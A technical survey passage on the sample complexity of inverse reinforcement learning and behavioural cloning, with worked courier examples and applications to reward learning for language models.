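2. Given a candidate reward, it estimates the expert's value, J^E(r), as the average total reward of the demonstrations. With linear rewards, it only has to average the features of the demonstrated actions once per stage. Multiplying these averages by θ gives the expert's value under any candidate.
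3. It uses the exploration data to estimate J*(r), the value of the best policy for that reward.
4. It subtracts the first value from the second and compares the result with the threshold.

Step 2 removes the dependence on S from the amount of expert data needed, because the learner no longer needs data on what the expert does in each state. It needs only the average features of what the expert does in the states that come up.

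| Problem class | Goal | Data from the expert | Data from the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, deterministic expert | Feasible set | SH questions | H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)) |
| Linear MDP | Feasible set | At least order S questions | – |
| Linear MDP, known policy | Feasible set | None | H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)) |
| Tabular with linear rewards | Scores | H³d/ε² · log(1/δ) | H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)) |
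| Linear MDP | Scores | H³d/ε² · log(1/δ) | H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)) |

Scoring rewards does not by itself reduce the exploration needed. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli proved that in tabular problems, every method needs at least order H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)) exploration episodes to score all rewards. This is the same order as the tabular bound for the feasible set, and CATY-IRL matches it up to logarithmic factors. With only one candidate reward, the lower bound falls to H³SA/ε² · log(1/δ).

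The authors have no lower bound for linear MDPs, though they conjecture that the factor d² is unavoidable. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs* (2022) gives some support for this in planning, proving that finding a policy within α of the best can take order d²H³/α² simulator queries in a linear MDP. The hard problems have only two states, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to learn about many features. A problem with few states can therefore still require many queries if d is large.

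### A good score does not make a reward safe to optimise

A low score means that the expert does nearly as well as possible under the reward, but it does not measure how well other behaviour does. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has a score of 0.01, but an agent trained on it would eat the soup. A reward of zero for everything has a perfect score for any expert, and an agent trained on it could do anything.

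More demonstrations provably can't fix this. Even if the learner knows the environment and the expert's policy exactly, no algorithm can always return a single reward under which every policy has about the same value as under the true reward. A reward is safe to optimise if all its near-optimal policies visit almost the same states and actions as the expert, which is a much stronger requirement than a low score.

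The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing a reward by 1,000 leaves its optimal policies unchanged but divides its score by 1,000, so the soup-loving reward with a score of 2 would then pass a threshold of 0.01. The paper also considers the ratio J^E/J*, which ignores scale but changes when a constant is added to the reward. It shows that no measure computed from these two values alone can avoid both problems and still say how far the expert is from optimal. A third reference point, such as the value of a random policy, would help. Scale matters in practice because the demonstrations don't fix the scale of a neural network's output.

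### What the lower bound means for a deep network

Lazzati and colleagues point out that any class of problems containing the linear MDPs also requires order S questions. They name classes with low Bellman rank or low eluder dimension, where ordinary reinforcement learning is still sample-efficient. They conclude that learning the feasible set takes stronger assumptions than reinforcement learning does.

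This also applies to deep networks, because a network can easily represent a feature that marks the main road. If instead the reward in each state can take any value, the learner learns nothing about one state from questions about another, and again needs order S answers. But the bound only applies to a learner who wants all the feasible rewards. A developer training a reward model wants one reward that works, so the 10^465 unfinished texts do not set a minimum number of demonstrations for that developer.

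### Linear transitions do not fit text

The upper bounds are harder to carry over. Each pair of an unfinished text and a next token leads to a different new text. The transition matrix, with a row for each pair and a column for each new text, therefore has a single 1 in every row, and no two rows have it in the same column. A linear MDP with d features can represent this matrix only if d is at least the number of rows. For text generation, that is about 10^470, one feature for every pair, which is no better than a table with one entry per pair.

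Text doesn't require the assumption of linear transitions, because the learner already knows the transitions. The count of demonstrations in the table, H³d/ε² · log(1/δ), requires only that the reward be linear in known features. If the whole reward comes with the last token, the developer can also treat a response as a single decision, which sets H to 1. The learner then needs about d/ε² · log(1/δ) demonstrations and no exploration data.

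The developer still has to find J*(r), the highest score any response can get under the candidate reward. This takes computation instead of data, but it can be just as prohibitive. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) proves that planning can take exponentially many queries even when the values of the best policy are linear in known features. The hard problems are trees in which each node is a sequence of actions, and text has the same structure. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) finds that if the features only have to describe values in reachable states, planning is tractable only when there are relatively few actions, a condition that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens doesn't meet.

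In practice, a developer would train a policy on the reward and use the policy's return as an estimate of J*(r). If the policy is imperfect, this estimate is too low, so the score is also too low and bad rewards can pass the test.

### A network has no given d

Linear theory assumes someone supplies the features. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* notes that this is difficult even in robotics, where features that describe values over the whole state space would have to encode the complicated shape of the part the robot can reach. A neural network learns its features from data, so there is no d to put into the formula.

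Lazzati and colleagues give two conditions for extending CATY-IRL to another class of problems. There must be a way to estimate J*(r) for every reward, and a moderate number of demonstrations must be enough to estimate the demonstrators' average reward accurately for every reward in the class at once. Under the second condition, the number of demonstrations needed depends on which rewards the developer allows instead of on d, and standard inequalities give a rough estimate of it. The following counts are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, treating each response as one decision.

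| Rewards the developer allows | Demonstrations that suffice |
|---|---|
| One fixed reward between 0 and 1 | 738 |
| Any of a million fixed rewards between 0 and 1 | 3,501 |
| Weighted sums of 4,096 fixed features, with weights of length at most 1 | About 4,800 |
| The same, with weights of length at most 64 | About 19 million |
| Any reward between 0 and 1 from a network with a billion 16-bit parameters | About 2.2 trillion |

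The second and last rows use Lazzati and colleagues' argument for finite sets of rewards, in which the count grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A billion parameters of 16 bits each can take 2^(16 billion) settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. The third and fourth rows assume features of length at most 1, so the average of n feature lists is typically off by a distance of about 1/√n, however many features there are. The feature dimension d matters only through the weights, which can be as long as √d, or 64 here, under the definition of a linear MDP. The fourth row is much larger than the third because its rewards can be 64 times as large while the required error is still 0.05.

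None of these counts includes S, the number of texts, but they range from hundreds to trillions depending on the developer's assumptions. The last row holds for every setting of the parameters, including ones that training would never reach, so it is probably far too pessimistic for an actual network.

A developer can get closer to the linear case by freezing a pretrained network and training only its last layer's weights. The features are then known, so the middle rows apply. But what people want may not be a weighted sum of those features, and then some error remains no matter how many demonstrations the developer collects.

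A developer may be able to list many features without knowing which few matter, a case between fixed and learned features. For ordinary reinforcement learning, *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) seeks methods whose sample needs depend on d, the number of listed features, only through its logarithm. Going from a thousand features to a million would then only double that factor. The sample needs still grow with the number of actions, however, and the useful features have to be on the list.

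Both papers by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli omit experiments, so they provide no measured sample counts to compare with these bounds, even for small problems.

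## Ask for the behaviour rather than every reward

A developer who wants an imitator needs only one reward that produces the right behaviour, and finding one takes far fewer demonstrations than finding every reward that fits. If the expert is soft-optimal and the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the imitation error after n demonstrations is about d/(2n) once n is large. This rate doesn't depend on the number of states or the horizon. But the proof guarantees it only for very large n, and an imitator that behaves well may still have learned the wrong reward.

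### A soft-optimal expert has no ties to break

The worst case for linear rewards relied on a courier who was indifferent between two roads and broke the tie differently at one depot in a million. A soft-optimal expert can't do this, because such an expert maximises

total reward + β · entropy.

Entropy measures how random the expert's choices are. It is 0 for someone who always takes the same action and ln 2, about 0.69, for an even split between two actions. The number β sets how much randomness is worth, and it is the same quantity that the courier example called λ. Only one policy maximises this sum from every state. It plays action a in state s with probability

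exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β),

where Q(s, a) is the total, including entropy, that the expert expects after taking a, and V(s) is the total the expert expects before choosing. An indifferent courier would take each road half the time at every depot. If the only feature marks the main road, the courier's habits at one depot therefore reveal the habits at all of them.

Everything in this section depends on this model of the expert, which human demonstrators may not fit.

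### Two ways to fit the demonstrations

Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly, without using rewards. It picks the policy from a chosen class that gives the recorded actions the highest probability (maximum likelihood). For a language model, this is next-token prediction, the same procedure used in supervised fine-tuning on written answers.

Entropy-regularised IRL searches over rewards instead. Its min-max form is

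min over r of max over π of [reward of π + β · entropy of π − average reward of the demonstrations].

The inner step finds the best total any policy could achieve under a candidate reward r. The outer step picks the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of that total. This shortfall is the compatibility score of Lazzati and colleagues with an entropy bonus added, so the zero reward no longer gets a perfect score for every expert. For the courier who takes the main road on 73% of mornings, with β = 0.3, the zero reward's loss is about 0.03 higher than the true reward's.

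### The two losses differ only by luck

Every reward has one soft-optimal policy, so a learner can also search for the reward whose policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this is nearly the same as the min-max search. For any single demonstration,

min-max loss + luck = −β · (sum of the log-probabilities of the recorded actions).

Luck is the sum, over the episode, of the value of each state that came up minus the average value of the states that could have come up. Here are two days on which the customer-loving courier takes the main road.

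| Outcome | Min-max loss | Luck | −β · log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the customer | 0.10 | +0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ends in the jam | 1.10 | −0.80 | 0.30 |

The courier made the same choices on both days, so the likelihood is the same. The min-max loss differs by 1 because it depends on the reward collected, which the traffic affects.

Luck averages to zero over many days, so with unlimited data both searches find the same rewards. With finite data and random transitions, each has a drawback. The min-max form uses only the average features of the demonstrations, here how often the day ended at the customer's door, while the likelihood also uses which road the courier took. Estimating the courier's preference equally well from outcomes alone takes about 11 times as many mornings. The drawback of the likelihood is that its loss may not be convex in the reward. The min-max loss is convex,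 so a learner who goes steadily downhill reaches the lowest point. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, two actions and two decisions in which the likelihood loss is 1.29 at one reward, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them, higher than at either.

In text generation, transitions are deterministic, so the prompt is the only source of randomness outside the policy. The IRL and cloning losses therefore match exactly on finite data only if IRL's inner step uses the same prompts as the demonstrations. Fitting a reward to written answers is then maximum likelihood, just like cloning, except that IRL considers only policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the chosen class.

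### Why the error falls as d/n

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure imitation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between whole trajectories. For text, this is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response is under the expert than under the imitator, averaged over the expert's responses. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that, for a fixed β and a large enough sample size n, the squared error in the weights is with high probability at most of order d\*/n, and so is the gap between the imitator's KL divergence and the lowest that any reward in the class achieves. The effective dimension d\* compares the noise in the demonstrations with the curvature of the loss. It equals βd if the transitions are deterministic and the model is well specified, meaning that the expert is exactly soft-optimal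 for some reward in the class.

The proof treats the loss as a bowl whose lowest point is the best set of weights. The demonstrations affect the min-max loss only through their average features, so sampling error tilts the bowl without changing its curvature. If the tilt has size g and the bowl has curvature c, the lowest point moves by about g/c, and the true loss at the new point is about g²/(2c) above its minimum. Since g shrinks as 1/√n with n demonstrations, the extra loss shrinks as 1/n.

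The factor of d appears because each weight contributes the same amount of error. In the well-specified deterministic case, the curvature of the loss along any direction is the variance of that feature across the expert's responses, divided by β. Sampling noise tilts the loss, and the average squared slope is the same variance divided by n. The variances cancel, so each weight adds β/(2n) to the loss and 1/(2n) to the KL divergence, and all d weights together add d/(2n) to the divergence. The argument still holds when the loss isn't exactly quadratic, because the rest of the proof shows that the curvature changes by at most a factor of e near the minimum.

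For example, suppose a writer's reward has one weight, for including a worked example in an answer, and β = 1. After 10,000 answers, the typical error in this weight is 0.02 if half the answers include an example and 0.10 if only 1% do. The expected KL divergence is 0.00005 nats in both cases, because the weight for the rare habit is less certain but also affects the writer's usual behaviour less.

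Unlike earlier results on recovering the weights, this result does not require the demonstrations to cover every state, because its error measure gives little importance to errors in directions where the demonstrations provide little information.

With 1,000 features and 10,000 demonstrations, the expected divergence is 1,000/20,000 = 0.05 nats per response, however long the responses are. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the frequency of any property of a response differs between expert and imitator by at most √(0.05/2), or 16 percentage points. A judge who sees one response and guesses which of the two wrote it will be right at most 58% of the time.

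The divergence falls as 1/n, but this limit on frequencies falls only as 1/√n, so halving the 16 points takes four times as many demonstrations. This is the usual 1/ε² scaling.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on the order βd/n for the curvature-weighted squared error in the weights. This lower bound is local: if the curvature at a reward is positive in every direction, then in any neighbourhood of that reward, however small, every method has an error of at least c·βd/n on some reward with probability at least one half, once n is large enough. It is therefore more relevant to a particular project than the tabular lower bound. But the constant c in the proof is about 0.00014, while the method's average error approaches βd/n, so the two results scale the same way with d and n but differ by a factor of about 7,000 in the n they imply for a given error.

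### The difficulty moves into the curvature

The figure of d/(2n) describes what happens as n grows without limit. The guarantee for finite samples starts only when n exceeds a minimum, which for deterministic transitions and a well-specified reward is of order

4B²d · log(1/δ)/(βλ\*).

B is the largest possible length of a response's total feature list, and λ\* is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, λ\* is close to zero and the minimum is very large.

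The curvatures in d perpendicular directions add up to at most B²/β, so the smallest is at most B²/(βd). Putting this best case into the formula cancels B and β and gives a minimum of 4d² · log(1/δ) demonstrations. With 1,000 features and 95% confidence, that is about 12 million demonstrations, or about 295 million with the constants in the proof, compared with 10,000 in the example above.

The paper also gives a guarantee that holds for every n, but it is much looser. The table compares the two guarantees for 1,000 features, assuming a fixed prompt, β = 1, weights and features of length at most 1, and equal curvature in all directions.

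| Demonstrations | Average divergence predicted for large n | Guarantee at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 nats | 6.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 nats | 0.06 nats |

The 6.0-nat guarantee is uninformative because no two policies in this class can differ by more than 4 nats. A developer with 10,000 demonstrations therefore has a plausible prediction of 0.05 nats but no proof of it. The paper reports no experiments showing how soon the prediction becomes accurate.

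Low curvature also makes the reward itself hard to estimate. Suppose a developer's features include an answer's length and the number of facts in it, and these nearly always rise together in the demonstrations. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount hardly changes which answers the writers would give, so the loss is almost flat in that direction. If β = 1 and the curvature there is 0.0001, the typical error along that direction after 10,000 demonstrations is 1.0, as large as the longest weight vector allowed in the table. Reducing it to 0.1 takes a million demonstrations. The imitator may be excellent well before then, because length and number of facts rarely vary separately in the writers' answers.

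If the curvature is exactly zero, more data do not help. The courier has two second-stage features, one for the customer's door and one for the jam. Raising both weights by the same amount turns a reward for hating jams into one for loving customers, but leaves the courier's behaviour unchanged. The curvature is about 0.12 in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, and 0 in the direction that raises both equally. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two sets of weights produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by a zero-curvature direction, and that these directions are the same at every reward in the class. Their bounds still hold if the learner ignores those directions and λ\* is the smallest positive curvature.

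### What cloning achieves with the same data

Cloning used to have a reputation for needing demonstrations in proportion to H², where H is the horizon. An early mistake can take the imitator into situations that the expert never faced, where it may go on making mistakes until the episode ends. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this scaling comes partly from the analysis and the loss function. Maximising the log-probability of the actions is maximum likelihood for whole trajectories, so it already accounts for later mistakes. If the class contains N policies and one of them is the expert's, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

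D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n.

D is the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions. D² runs from 0 to 2 and is never larger than the KL divergence. Like the IRL bound, this bound contains neither the number of states nor the horizon.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, D² is at most 0.0034. The imitator's average on any score between 0 and 1 is then at most D, or 0.058, below the expert's. If the expert is deterministic, the bound on this gap tightens to 8 log(2N/δ)/n, or 0.014. For experts whose choices vary, as writers' choices do, Foster and colleagues prove that the gap can't generally shrink faster than 1/√n.

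A deep network has far more than a million possible settings. With the billion 16-bit parameters assumed earlier, the same argument requires about 9 trillion demonstrations to keep the loss in score below 0.05. If the log-probabilities are instead based on weighted sums of d fixed features, D² falls as d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for IRL.

The bound is independent of the horizon H only if log N does not grow with H. That assumption is reasonable for a transformer, which uses the same parameters at every position. If a learner has a separate rule for each decision, log N grows in proportion to H. The guarantee in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) sums the KL divergence over decisions, and it also grows in proportion to H.

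Foster and colleagues tested how the horizon affects imitation by training networks to imitate other networks of the same design. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitator noticeably worse. In a language-like task, where the model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, the imitator got worse as the sequences became longer. They attribute this to the expert, since networks that handle longer sequences were more complex by a measure based on the size of their weights. People are not networks of the same design as the imitator, so these experiments do not cover the case where the imitator's policy class excludes the expert.

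That case is harder for cloning. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that cloning can have a D² about H times that of the best policy in the class, even with unlimited data. If the best policy has a D² of 0.001 and responses run to 200 tokens, the cloned policy's could be around 0.2. The paper also proves that every method that adds up a separate loss for each token incurs a factor of order H on some problem. The example behind this second result uses an extremely small mismatch and no shared parameters, so it may not describe a transformer. A method that compares the probabilities of whole responses avoids the factor, but it has to search over pairs of policies and is impractical.

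The IRL bound has no factor of H under misspecification, partly because its baseline is stricter. The baseline is the KL divergence of the best reward in the class, which a few odd responses can make large. Suppose 1% of the demonstrations are responses that are e^50 times more likely under the expert than under the best available policy. They add half a nat to the KL divergence but only about 0.01 to D². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee would then be weak, even though the imitator could match the expert on the other 99%.

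### When IRL needs fewer demonstrations

Cloning and IRL have the same d/n rate in the well-specified deterministic case, so the choice depends on whether the expert's reward or policy is simpler to describe. A courier may just want to reach the customer, while the best route from each street corner depends on the whole map. A reward with a few features can capture that goal, even when no simple policy class can capture the routes. Cloning is better in the opposite case, when the expert follows a simple rule that isn't soft-optimal for any reward in the developer's class. If a developer uses the same large network for the policy and the reward, IRL has no obvious advantage.

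IRL has a clearer advantage if the quality the developer cares about is a weighted sum of the known features. The imitator then has to match only the expert's average features, not the whole distribution of responses. With weights and features of length at most 1 and no entropy bonus, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound for this case guarantees that 10,000 demonstrations bring the imitator within 0.06 of the expert's average reward, at 95% confidence and on a scale from −1 to 1. The bound does not depend on the number of features, but the guarantee no longer holds if people also care about something the features omit.

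Knowing the environment's transitions can also help. Foster and colleagues cite results for tabular problems with a separate rule at each step, where this knowledge reduces the horizon's contribution from H² to H^(3/2). It gives IRL no special advantage for text, because the transitions just append a token and the cloned model already takes the whole text so far as input.

The drawback of IRL is that the learner has to find the best policy for each candidate reward, or at least improve one as the reward changes. Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, proved that their method needs on the order of 1/ε² simulator samples to find a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal. Their guarantee that the policy trained on that reward is within ε of the expert's requires on the order of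 1/ε⁴ samples. These samples are separate from the demonstrations. For a language model, they are responses the model generates during training, which take computation but no human time.

### Good imitation does not identify the reward

A learner can also clone the expert and then infer a reward. The least-squares method in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* does this, estimating the policy by maximum likelihood with a penalty for complexity.

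If a cloned policy gives every action a positive probability, there is always a reward that produces it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a policy p is exactly soft-optimal for the reward β · log p(a | s), which they call myopic because it makes every later state equally valuable. For the courier with β = 0.3, this reward is −0.09 for the main road, −0.39 for the back street and −0.21 for any action at the second stage. It reproduces the courier's behaviour exactly but assigns no value to reaching the customer or avoiding the jam.

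If roadworks reduced the main road's chance of reaching the customer from 0.8 to 0.2, the customer-loving courier would take it on 27% of mornings, but the myopic reward would still predict 73%.

The equivalent for a language model is to reward each token with its log-probability under the cloned model. Training on that reward with the matching entropy bonus would reproduce the cloned model, so any test that compared its responses with the writers' would give the same result as before. Even imitation with zero KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that the developer has found the reward the writers were pursuing.

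## Check access to the environment and to the expert

Behavioural cloning needs only the demonstrations, but learning a reward usually also requires finding out how the environment responds to each action and what the expert would do in situations the demonstrations leave out. Theorems differ widely in how much access to the environment and the expert they assume, and a bound is of little use to a project that has less.

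### Levels of access to the environment

Suppose the courier has a third decision, whether to turn off the road in a jam, and an observer wants to know how often turning off still gets the courier to the customer's door. Estimating this to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 tries. How hard those tries are to collect depends on what the observer can do.

| Access | What the project must have | What a bound counts | Price of 738 tries |
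|---|---|---|---|
| Known transitions | An exact rule for the next state | Nothing | 0 |
| Simulator access | A program that can start in any state | Single draws of the next state | 738 draws |
| Local simulator | A system that can return to states it has already visited | Continuations from those states | 738 continuations, plus a morning or two to find a jam |
| Episodes from the start | The real environment and permission to act in it | Whole episodes, including those that miss the jam | About 1,500 mornings on the back street |
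| Fixed dataset | Records of someone else's choices | Records, with a penalty for poor coverage | No number of tries is on offer |

In 1,000 recorded mornings, the soft-optimal courier runs into about 281 jams. If the courier turns off the road in a tenth of them, the observer sees this about 28 times, which gives a margin of error of 0.26.

Each kind of access in the table can reproduce the one below it, but not the reverse. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reproducing one whole episode takes H draws from a simulator. But *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) proves that even with a local simulator, a learner who has only a class of candidate policies can need an unmanageable number of samples, even if the class contains an optimal policy.

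### Doing without a simulator

The tabular bound of Metelli and colleagues assumes simulator access. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the first sample bound for a learner that can only play episodes from the start state and ask the expert for an action in the states it reaches. Its method, AceIRL, tracks a margin of error for the reward of each state-action pair. It plans each batch of episodes to shrink the errors that affect plausibly optimal policies, and stops when the total uncertainty from the start state is small enough. In the worst case, AceIRL needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples for rewards between 0 and 1, the same as the paper's bound for uniform sampling with a simulator.

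Although the bounds have the same order, learning without a simulator can take many more samples. Experiments counted the samples each method needed to find a policy that lost less than 0.4 on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. In an environment with four paths of uncertain quality, uniform sampling with a simulator needed about 1,900 samples, AceIRL needed 10,780 and random exploration needed 17,840. In a small grid world, where every state is easy to reach, AceIRL needed 48 samples and uniform sampling with a simulator needed 43.

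The bound also relies on a lenient measure of error. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, constructed problems in which this measure is zero although the recovered set of rewards is far from the true one, because the measure does not properly account for mistakes in the estimated transitions. Their own measure compares two rewards by the value of a policy under each, averaged over the states that the policy visits. It ignores states that no policy can reach, which is necessary because a learner without a simulator can never observe them. They prove guarantees under this measure both for learning from episodes that begin at the start state and for learning from fixed datasets.

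### One response to one prompt

A developer whose model writes a single response is in the top row of the table, because each token the model adds leads to exactly one new state. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, call such transitions "simple, known, and deterministic", and point out that a developer can return to a state by feeding the unfinished text to the model again.

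The tabular formula gives about 10^943 environment samples for 100-token responses, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error of 0.1, but the developer needs none of them. The developer still has to sample prompts, because nobody knows exactly what users will ask.

### Customers, tools and robots

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also describes text generation as a process with deterministic transitions, but only for a single exchange between user and model. If the model instead handles refund requests over six turns, with a real customer and a live payment system, the state after each reply includes the customer's next message, which is random and which the developer cannot compute.

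Even a crude description of this task, with 20 situations, 5 kinds of reply and 6 turns, requires many samples. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the tabular formula gives about 50 million samples to recover the feasible reward set, leaving out constants. If the transitions were known and the expert were deterministic, 120 questions to the expert would be enough. The developer can't return a customer to an earlier point in a conversation to try a different reply, so the data must come from whole conversations or old logs. Experiments also have consequences, since a refund issued as a test is a real refund.

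The developer could have a second model play the customer. That restores simulator access, but to a different environment. If 10% of simulated customers give up when asked for a photo of the damage, and 30% of real ones do, more simulated conversations only give a more precise estimate of the 10%. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies learners who can return to earlier states during training but not afterwards, and its theory assumes the transitions are the same in both phases.

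Physical robots pose a similar difficulty. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes resets as impractical when it is hard to put a robot into a particular state. After each attempt, someone has to return the robot and any objects it moved to their starting positions.

### Questions to a person

Access to the expert is separate from access to the environment, and for text it is the more expensive of the two, because only the expert actions take a person's time. Some theorems combine them. In the simulator setting that Lindner and colleagues use as their baseline, one query returns both a next state and an expert action. In the tabular example with 100 states, 1,000 expert actions were enough.

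At 30 seconds each, 1,000 answers take about 8 hours. The 37,000 questions for an expert whose rarest choice has probability 0.01 would take about 300 hours.

Some of these questions have no sensible answer. The theorems let the learner pick any state, which for text includes "The sky is because of the". A writer asked for the next token will try to make the sentence work, and that choice is weak evidence of what the writer would want from a good answer. Even in sensible text, people don't choose words one token at a time. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about driving, where it is more natural for a person to drive for a while in a simulator than to label many unrelated snapshots.

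A 200-token answer contains 200 expert decisions, but all of them lie along the path the writer chose. A developer who collects written answers therefore has roughly the access to the expert described in the "episodes from the start" row, whichever row describes their access to the environment.

### A model as the expert

If the expert is an AI model, the restrictions mostly disappear. The model accepts any unfinished text. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* notes that one pass of the network over a finished response gives the probability of every token in it, usually much faster than generating the response.

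Each answer from a person shows only one choice, so estimating how often they would make that choice to within 0.05 can take 738 answers. With a model, the developer can compute the exact probability in one pass. This reduces the 37,000 questions to 1,000, one for each state and stage, because the developer doesn't have to wait for rare actions to appear. If the model is soft-optimal for some reward, the developer can also use its probabilities to calculate the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt.

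This only works if the developer runs the model or its provider returns probabilities. It also yields the model's reward. If the project is about what people want, the developer avoids the sampling problem but needs data from people to find out how closely the model's choices match theirs.

### How many questions, if the learner chooses them well

Bajgar and colleagues give a bound on questions to a noisy expert when the learner picks the states. They assume known transitions, a soft-optimal expert whose randomness β the learner knows, and a prior distribution over rewards. Their method asks about the state where an answer is expected to reveal most about whether the learner's current action there is a mistake. They prove that, on average, the learner needs at most

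4 ln 3 · A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ · (1 − exp(−(1 − γ)ε/β))²)

questions before its policy is within ε of optimal with probability 1 − δ, where γ is the discount factor. The proof shows that every question yields some minimum amount of information while the policy is still unreliable, and then divides the initial uncertainty by that minimum.

For 100 states, 4 actions, β = 0.25, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion questions. In the paper's experiments on random 10-by-10 grids with the same β, ε and δ, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the target within 50 questions. The grids had only two possible starting squares, so most states hardly mattered, and the bound doesn't account for this. The bound also grows in proportion to 1/δ, so cutting the risk of failure tenfold makes it ten times larger, whereas most IRL bounds grow only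 with log(1/δ).

Choosing questions badly can be worse than not choosing them at all. An earlier rule selects questions where the expert's action is hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a jail square, where every action has the same effect and the expert therefore acts at random. Every question the rule selected was about the jail, and the answers gave no information about the reward. Text has many similar cases. For example, a writer who is equally happy with "big" and "large" is unpredictable for reasons that reveal nothing about the reward.

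### The search inside every reward update

IRL methods usually have to repeat the inner search for the best policy after each change to the reward. For a language model, each inner search is a reinforcement learning run. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that on some problems the usual nested methods need on the order of A^T interactions to get within half the maximum value of the expert, where A is the number of actions available at each decision and T is the number of decisions. As with the combination lock, the learner may have to try nearly every sequence of actions, even though the demonstrations already show one that works.

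Their remedy is to start the learner in states the expert visited. One version works backwards, first placing the learner in a state the expert reached at the last decision and training a policy for that decision alone. It then moves back one decision at a time, each time trying a random action and following the policies already trained to the end of the episode. Each stage takes on the order of T³A²/ε² interactions, times the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and rewards.

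With 3 actions, 50 decisions, a million candidates of each kind and a loss of at most 0.1 per decision, the guarantee requires about 4 × 10^14 interactions, leaving out constants. There are 7 × 10^23 possible action sequences. Below about 28 decisions, trying every sequence takes fewer interactions than the guarantee requires.

The drawback is that the learner trains in the expert's states but has to reach them by itself afterwards. A small error at each decision can then reduce the total reward by up to T² times that error over an episode of T decisions, and Swamy and colleagues show that this can happen. They therefore start some training episodes from expert states and others from the usual starting states. Given 25 demonstrations, this mixture learned faster than a standard IRL method in four of five simulated control tasks. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to reset the learner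 to an arbitrary state in the real world.

Such resets are easy for text. Chang and colleagues trained a model with a reward learned from comparisons, restarting it from partial sentences in existing responses. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 judged the results better than those of PPO, which always starts from the prompt.

Starting from the expert's states can mislead a learner that cannot copy the expert, and practice on states the learner cannot reach by itself is wasted at best. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get there. Similarly, a small language model might complete an expert's proof from the middle but never find its opening idea.

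Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, had already shown that no IRL method is efficient on all problems of this kind. The 2025 paper cites their work for a lower bound. With H decisions and a class of up to 2^H policies that excludes the expert's, any method may need about as many queries as there are policies, even if it can query a simulator or an expert who reports how valuable each action is. The obstacle is computation rather than a shortage of demonstrations. With known transitions, their method STILE needs few demonstrations, but it compares every pair of candidate policies, which is about 500 billion pairs for a million candidates.

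Starting from expert states works under a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. For every reward and every policy in the class, the class must contain another policy that improves on the current one almost as much as a free choice of action would, on average over the expert's states. The loss then grows with H instead of H². In the paper's experiments, starting from both expert states and states from weaker policies that the learner could imitate worked better than starting from expert states alone.

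### Replacing the search with classification and regression

The inner search disappears altogether if the expert is soft-optimal, because the expert has already solved it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the fact that every reward consistent with a soft-optimal policy π has the form

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

A classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state estimates π. Only V, the value of each state, is then missing, and the demonstrations cannot determine it. The developer supplies the missing information by stating the reward of one reference action a₀ in every state, say g(s) for doing nothing. Putting a₀ into the formula gives

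V(s) = g(s) − β log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′)],

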